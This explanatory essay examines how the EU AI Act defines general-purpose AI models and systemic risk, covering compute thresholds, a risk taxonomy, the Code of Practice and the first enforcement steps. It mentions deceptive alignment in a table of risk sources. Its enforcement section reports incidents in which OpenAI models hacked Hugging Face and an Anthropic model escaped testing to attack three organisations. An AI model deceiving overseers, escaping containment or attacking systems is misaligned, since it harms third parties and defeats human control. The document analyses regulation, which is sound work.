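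Researchers also dispute whether emergence is a real property of models. Rylan Schaeffer and two Stanford colleagues argued in 2023 that many sudden jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a model earns a point only if it gets all five digits of a sum right. If it gets each digit right half the time, independently, it scores about 3%. If it improves to 90% per digit, it scores about 59%, so its score rises almost twentyfold while its accuracy on each digit less than doubles.

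The objection makes emergence the weakest of the four tests because, if they are right, a model could pass or fail depending on how the regulator chooses to score it. The ability is still just as useful or dangerous, since the larger model in the example can do sums that the smaller one mostly can't.

Uuk and colleagues proposed setting a threshold for each test and treating a system as general-purpose if it passes any one of them. They worried that developers would "game" the law by deliberately making their systems do too few tasks or score badly. Under this rule, a system would have to fail all four tests to avoid being classified as general-purpose. But the rule would also include a system that wrongly passes a single test. The crude autocomplete program might pass on quantity, and failing the performance test would not then exclude it. AlphaGo might pass on performance despite playing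 only one game.

Gutierrez and his co-authors partly anticipated this, writing that any count of tasks must consider performance and that the four approaches work best together. It would probably be better to combine quantity and performance by counting only the tasks a system does to a set standard, and to keep adaptability as a separate test for general models inside narrow products.

### What the EU adopted

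ChatGPT's release in late 2022 made the problem urgent. Aspen Digital's *Lineage Entries* describes negotiators trying until the last minute to fit general-purpose models into a framework for narrow uses.

Parliament's text of May 2023, quoted in Data Protection Report's *The AI Act* (2023), defined a general-purpose system as one that people can use in and adapt to many different applications it was not "intentionally and specifically designed" for. Gutierrez and his co-authors wrote that this resembled their definition. It clearly does, and both contain the phrase "intentionally and specifically". They did not say that Parliament had taken the wording from them, and the resemblance doesn't show whether it did.

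However, Parliament wrote "applications" where the 2022 definition has "tasks". An image classifier does one task but has many applications, and its developer may not have designed it for most of them. Parliament's wording could therefore cover the narrow tools that Gutierrez's group wanted to exclude.

Parliament's position, adopted in June 2023, defined "foundation models" as models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks, and placed specific duties on their providers. According to the law firm CMS, the final Act doesn't use that term. It defines general-purpose AI models, and treats a system built on such a model as a general-purpose AI system if it can serve a variety of purposes.

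Under the final definition, a general-purpose AI model "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be built into a variety of other systems. Gutierrez's group had favoured the phrase "distinct tasks", but the final definition drops the condition about training, so a model that does a hundred tasks can now qualify even if its developer trained it for every one of them. This makes the definition broader than the 2022 one, and regulators don't have to argue about what the developer intended. The word "competently" also adds a requirement that the model be capable, and Gutierrez's group had carefully kept capability separate from generality.

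### A threshold for computing power

The final definition still doesn't specify how much generality is "significant". In a summary of *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems* with the same title, Uuk (2023) had expected the Commission and European standards bodies, rather than the negotiators, to work out the criteria. The Commission set a criterion in July 2025, but didn't base it on any of the four tests.

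The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) classify a model by how much computing went into training it and what it can produce, rather than by a list of capabilities, which the Commission considered unworkable. A model is likely to be general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP (floating-point operations, each a single piece of arithmetic) and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A much higher threshold, 10^25 FLOP, applies to models that may pose systemic risk.

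For many language models, developers can estimate the total as 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. Calculating this is far easier than testing a model on thousands of tasks, and a developer can't lower the result by making the model perform badly on tests.

The threshold is a rough guide, however. The Commission based it on the computing power typically used to train a model with one billion parameters, because a recital (an explanatory passage) in the Act says that models of at least that size, trained on a large amount of data, should count as general. But the largest of the eight models in the Commission's annex, with 3.8 billion parameters, falls below the threshold at 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The smallest, with 600 million, is above it at 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP because its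 developer used about eleven times as much data.

The Commission first proposed a threshold of 10^22, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the two texts by the law firm Orrick. The Commission raised the threshold after deciding that some of its earlier examples, which academics and non-profits had trained for research, were not typical of the models the Act should cover.

Under the guidelines, a model above the threshold doesn't count as general-purpose if it can do only a narrow set of tasks, and a model below it can count if it is unusually general. These exceptions are sensible, and small models make them necessary. A developer can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, and the computing that went into the large one doesn't count towards the small one's total. But applying an exception still requires deciding whether a model is general enough, and "significant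 generality" remains undefined, as Technology's Legal Edge points out in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The Commission may add benchmarks later, which would bring its approach closer to Moës's proposal. Fernandez Llorca, Gomez and Sanchez, writing for the Commission's research centre, had also favoured standardised evaluation of what a model can do.

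The EU amended the Act in 2026, but none of the eight main changes listed in Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) alters the definition of a general-purpose AI model. The Commission's *General FAQ* still gave the 10^23 threshold in April 2026. One amendment makes the definition more important, because the EU's AI Office now has exclusive power to supervise an AI system that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The model's classification therefore helps determine who regulates the system.

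The definition now has practical consequences too. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Fines can reach 3% of a company's global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

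### Four systems under both approaches

Four examples show where the 2022 definition and the guidelines agree. One is MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns to play games without being told the rules.

| System | 2022 definition | Commission's guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | Fixed-purpose | Not general-purpose |
| Voice assistant made of narrow parts | Fixed-purpose | No part is a general-purpose model |
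| GPT-3 | General-purpose | General-purpose |
| MuZero | General-purpose, according to its authors | Not general-purpose |

The image classifier is straightforward. Its developer trained it for the one task it does, and it generates no language, images or video.

The voice assistant fails both tests. It fails the 2022 definition because each part was trained for its own task, and combining the parts doesn't make the assistant general-purpose. Under the guidelines, the assistant is a system, so the test applies to the models inside it. Its speech recogniser produces text and might exceed 10^23 FLOP, but the Commission excludes models that can only transcribe speech. An assistant built on a large language model could pass.

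GPT-3 qualifies under the 2022 definition because it can do tasks that OpenAI didn't specifically train it for. OpenAI reported 175 billion parameters and about 300 billion training tokens, so the Commission's formula gives roughly 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP, only about three times the threshold. GPT-3 also generates text and can handle a wide range of tasks.

The disagreement is over MuZero. Gutierrez and his co-authors listed it as general-purpose because it starts with no information about its surroundings and learns about them. The guidelines say a model trained for chess or video games is not general-purpose, even if its training used 10^24 FLOP.

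The guidelines' answer is better, even by the paper's own definition. DeepMind trained MuZero separately for each game. The version that learned Go can't play chess, and its developers chose the game before training it, which matches the paper's description of a fixed-purpose system.

If training from scratch counts as adaptation, the definition excludes almost nothing. The authors could argue that "MuZero" means the learning method, which DeepMind adapted to many games, but then an image classifier would also qualify, because developers can train the same method to recognise tumours, birds or road signs. Triguero and colleagues note that researchers commonly reuse one classification technique on different datasets with very minor changes.

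The final Act's focus on models makes this confusion less likely, although the Act doesn't separately define "AI model". In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) propose that a model consists of its architecture and trained parameters. By that definition, DeepMind made a different MuZero model for each game, and each is fixed-purpose.

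## What counts as a systemic risk from general-purpose AI?

The EU AI Act puts extra duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models, because those models may pose "systemic risk". The last of Gutierrez's four main projects catalogues possible risks of this kind. It starts from the Act's definition, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces in its online edition of the law.

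The definition has three parts. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, which runs from the model's developer through the companies that build on the model to their customers.

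A model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in software would probably meet all three conditions. Weaker models can't do this, the attacks could shut down hospitals or power grids, and many products built on the model could inherit the ability.

In finance, systemic risk usually means that connected institutions fail together and bring down the whole system. For example, one bank defaults, and then the banks that lent to it can't pay their own debts. The Act requires scale but not connected failures. If a terrorist used a model to make a pathogen, that could count as a systemic risk even though no chain of institutions had failed.

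### Which models the rules cover

A model comes under the systemic-risk rules in one of two ways, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. It can have high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. Or the Commission can designate it as having equivalent capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel.

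The threshold for systemic risk is 100 times the one for general-purpose models. By the Commission's formula, a model with 100 billion parameters reaches it after training on about 17 trillion tokens.

The threshold is fixed at 10^25 FLOP while "the most advanced" models keep changing, so a model can fall well behind the frontier and still be above the threshold. The experts who chaired the drafting of the EU's safety code for these models assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. In their statement introducing the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years. They wanted the Commission to update the threshold and give providers a quick way to contest the presumption.

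The European Commission's *Recital 111* calls the threshold "initial" and says that benchmarks should supplement it, but the consolidated text of July 2026 still sets it at 10^25.

Under either route, the law can classify a model as having systemic risk before anyone has identified a particular risk, so someone still has to decide which risks to look for.

### Thirteen risks and fifty sources

For *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) searched the academic literature for these risks. Risto Uuk led the work, and Gutierrez, listed as independent, and six others contributed. They did a systematic review, as Gutierrez had done for US law, but this time three people screened the documents.

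They took their search terms partly from the Act and partly from a first look at eight papers on large-scale harm. They tried two searches on samples from the databases Web of Science, Scopus and MyHein. The looser search accepted words such as "systemic" and "risk" anywhere in a record, and 13% of its results were relevant. The stricter one required phrases such as "systemic risk" or "societal harm", and 25% of its results were relevant, so they used the stricter search.

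The search returned 1,781 documents, or 1,452 without duplicates. The three researchers independently read every title and abstract and settled their disagreements by discussion. They checked 112 documents in full and kept 86.

From these they drew 13 categories of risk. The paper lists them alphabetically, but they are easier to remember in four groups:

| Group | Categories | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
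| Conflict and control | Control, security, warfare | AI acting against human interests; cyberwar and arms races; nuclear, chemical, biological and radiological weapons |
| Public life | Democracy, governance, information, power | Lost trust in institutions; failures of oversight; distorted communication; power concentrated in whoever controls AI |
| People's treatment and livelihoods | Discrimination, economy, fundamental rights | Large-scale bias; job losses and financial instability; violations of rights |
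| Nature and the long term | Environment, harms to non-humans, irreversible change | Pollution and climate change; suffering of animals or AI; lasting damage to social structures and relationships |

The authors also list 50 sources of risk. A source is something that causes or contributes to a harm, while the risk concerns the harm itself. The paper's main tables don't match sources to categories, so the last column here is an interpretation:

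| Source | What it means | Risk it could feed |
|---|---|---|
| Energy-intensive processes | Training models and storing data use a lot of energy | Environment |
| Ability to persuade | People can use AI to manipulate others | Democracy |
| Deceptive alignment | A model seems to share human goals during development but behaves dangerously once in use | Control |
| Winner-take-all dynamics | A few organisations gain most of the advantage from AI | Power |
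| Algorithmic monoculture | A few models dominate, so their failures affect everyone | Economy |
| Rapid development outpacing regulation | AI changes faster than the law | Governance |

Algorithmic monoculture shows how a source of risk can lead to harm. Suppose most banks rely on the same two or three models to decide when to sell bonds, and the models share a blind spot because their developers trained them on similar data. Each bank tests its model and finds that it works better than the old one. Then an event occurs that the models all misjudge, and they recommend selling the same bonds. Prices collapse, which prompts more sales.

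No single bank would have found the problem by testing its own model, because the danger came from other banks making the same choice. This would also be a systemic risk in the financial sense. But it might not meet the Act's definition, which requires the risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities, because mediocre models could cause the same crash if enough banks used them.

### What the taxonomy leaves undecided

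The review lists the risks that scholars have described, but it doesn't rank them or assess whether they are plausible. One of the 86 documents is about the catastrophic risks of finding alien AI during the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. A risk's inclusion therefore doesn't show that it is likely, and a regulator would need to do a lot more work before using the list to set priorities.

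Uuk and colleagues described this as a first version, based on a rapid reading of the documents. They planned a fuller analysis and several rounds of revision. They acknowledged that their search terms might have missed relevant work, and many of the documents had not been peer reviewed.

Of the 86 documents, 52 appeared before 2023, so most of the evidence for a taxonomy of general-purpose AI comes from scholars writing before ChatGPT was widely used. Their concerns may still be valid, but it is harder to say which of them are specific to today's most capable models.

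Some of the entries also overlap, so the fifty shouldn't be read as independent causes. "AI objectives misaligned with human intentions" and "indifference to human values" are listed as separate sources, but both describe AI developing goals that people don't share. The governance risk, that AI changes too quickly and is too complex to govern well, is hard to tell apart from the source about development outpacing regulation. Both are close to what Gutierrez had earlier called the pacing problem.

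Harms to non-humans are the hardest category to fit into the Act's definition, which doesn't mention animals or AI systems. EU fundamental rights belong to people. These harms would probably fit best under "society as a whole", if that includes a society's obligations to other beings. They would still have to affect the EU market and be specific to the most advanced capabilities. AI suffering might meet that last condition more easily than harm to animals if the most advanced models were the only ones that could suffer, since factory farms could use ordinary software to harm animals on a huge scale.

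### The four risks that providers must always assess

The EU needed a list that companies could act on. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for providers to meet their duties under the Act. Those that don't sign must comply in some other way. Its safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, and it requires signatories to assess four risks in every case:

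- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, including making such weapons much easier to develop or use.
- Loss of control, when people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- Cyber offence, meaning large-scale, sophisticated attacks on computer systems.
- Harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

These cover only part of the taxonomy:

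| Treatment in the code | Categories |
|---|---|
| Always assessed | Control, warfare |
| Always assessed in part | Security (cyberattacks); information, democracy and fundamental rights (manipulation) |
| On a wider list of examples | Discrimination, economy, environment, harms to non-humans, power |
| No entry of their own | Governance, irreversible change |

Signatories must draw on the wider list when they consider what else could go wrong. It names non-human welfare and concentration of power, so the drafters thought that even these could qualify as systemic risks. But a provider can decide that a risk on this list isn't systemic after considering it, which it can't do with the main four. The code treats irreversibility as a feature that helps make a risk systemic, not as a separate risk.

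Once a provider has identified a risk, it must estimate how likely and severe the harm is and decide whether the risk is acceptable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that if the risk isn't acceptable, the provider must add safeguards and repeat the process until it is.

### Are slow harms too slow for the list?

Uuk and colleagues concluded that systemic harms are usually "cumulative and aggregate effects", closer to climate change than to a sudden accident. They wanted better ways to measure effects on society, and thought providers should bear some responsibility for the harm. Three of the code's four mandatory risks centre on attacks, accidents or a model escaping control, and only the fourth, manipulation, looks like it could easily build up over years.

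There is a good case for the short list. A provider can test before release whether a model helps people make a pathogen or break into a network. No test can measure how much the same model will weaken trust in elections over ten years, because that depends on other companies, politicians and the public. For the four mandatory risks, the code asks providers to define measurable levels of capability at which they will need stronger safeguards, which would be very hard for inequality.

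The short list also follows from the definition. Biased models and data centres that use a lot of energy can do harm without any frontier capability, and other laws can deal with them. The chairs of the drafting group wanted the Commission to enforce the systemic-risk duties only for risks specific to frontier models. A long list might encourage companies to write a paragraph on each of 13 categories without investigating any of them properly.

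The drawback is that no one may be responsible for cumulative harms. If ten providers each correctly conclude that their model adds only slightly to unemployment or the concentration of power, the total could still be large. Asking each provider for a longer report wouldn't fix this. A public body that can see the whole market is better placed to measure the total, and the taxonomy would be more useful to that body than to any one provider.

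### The first enforcement cases

Since August 2026, the AI Office has had the power to demand documents, obtain access to models for testing, require safeguards and impose fines, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the staff of its evaluation unit at 36 when enforcement began, while the code's chairs had called for 100 in its safety unit.

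Mätzler notes that in its first information requests, the office asked providers of systemic-risk models extra questions about their additional duties. By then the Commission had two serious incidents to consider. OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Both incidents involve loss of control and cyberattacks, two of the four risks on the code's short list.

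On 11 September a Commission spokesperson said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. According to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. The Commission later asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU and what the companies had changed. Uuk (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that it also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

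Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or in January. The Commission replied that it had only requested information and was still assessing the answers, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Both incidents happened during tests, so some lawyers think the Act doesn't cover them. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The code supports the idea that assessment should start early, since its signatories agree to assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release, but it is voluntary and can't extend the law.

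Whether the exemption applies may depend largely on whether the models were already on the EU market. Cornelißen reports that in September the Commission would not say which versions were available there. If the exemption applies, the Act has what Gutierrez called a targeting gap, because a model that breaks into another company's servers during a test can do as much damage as one already on sale.
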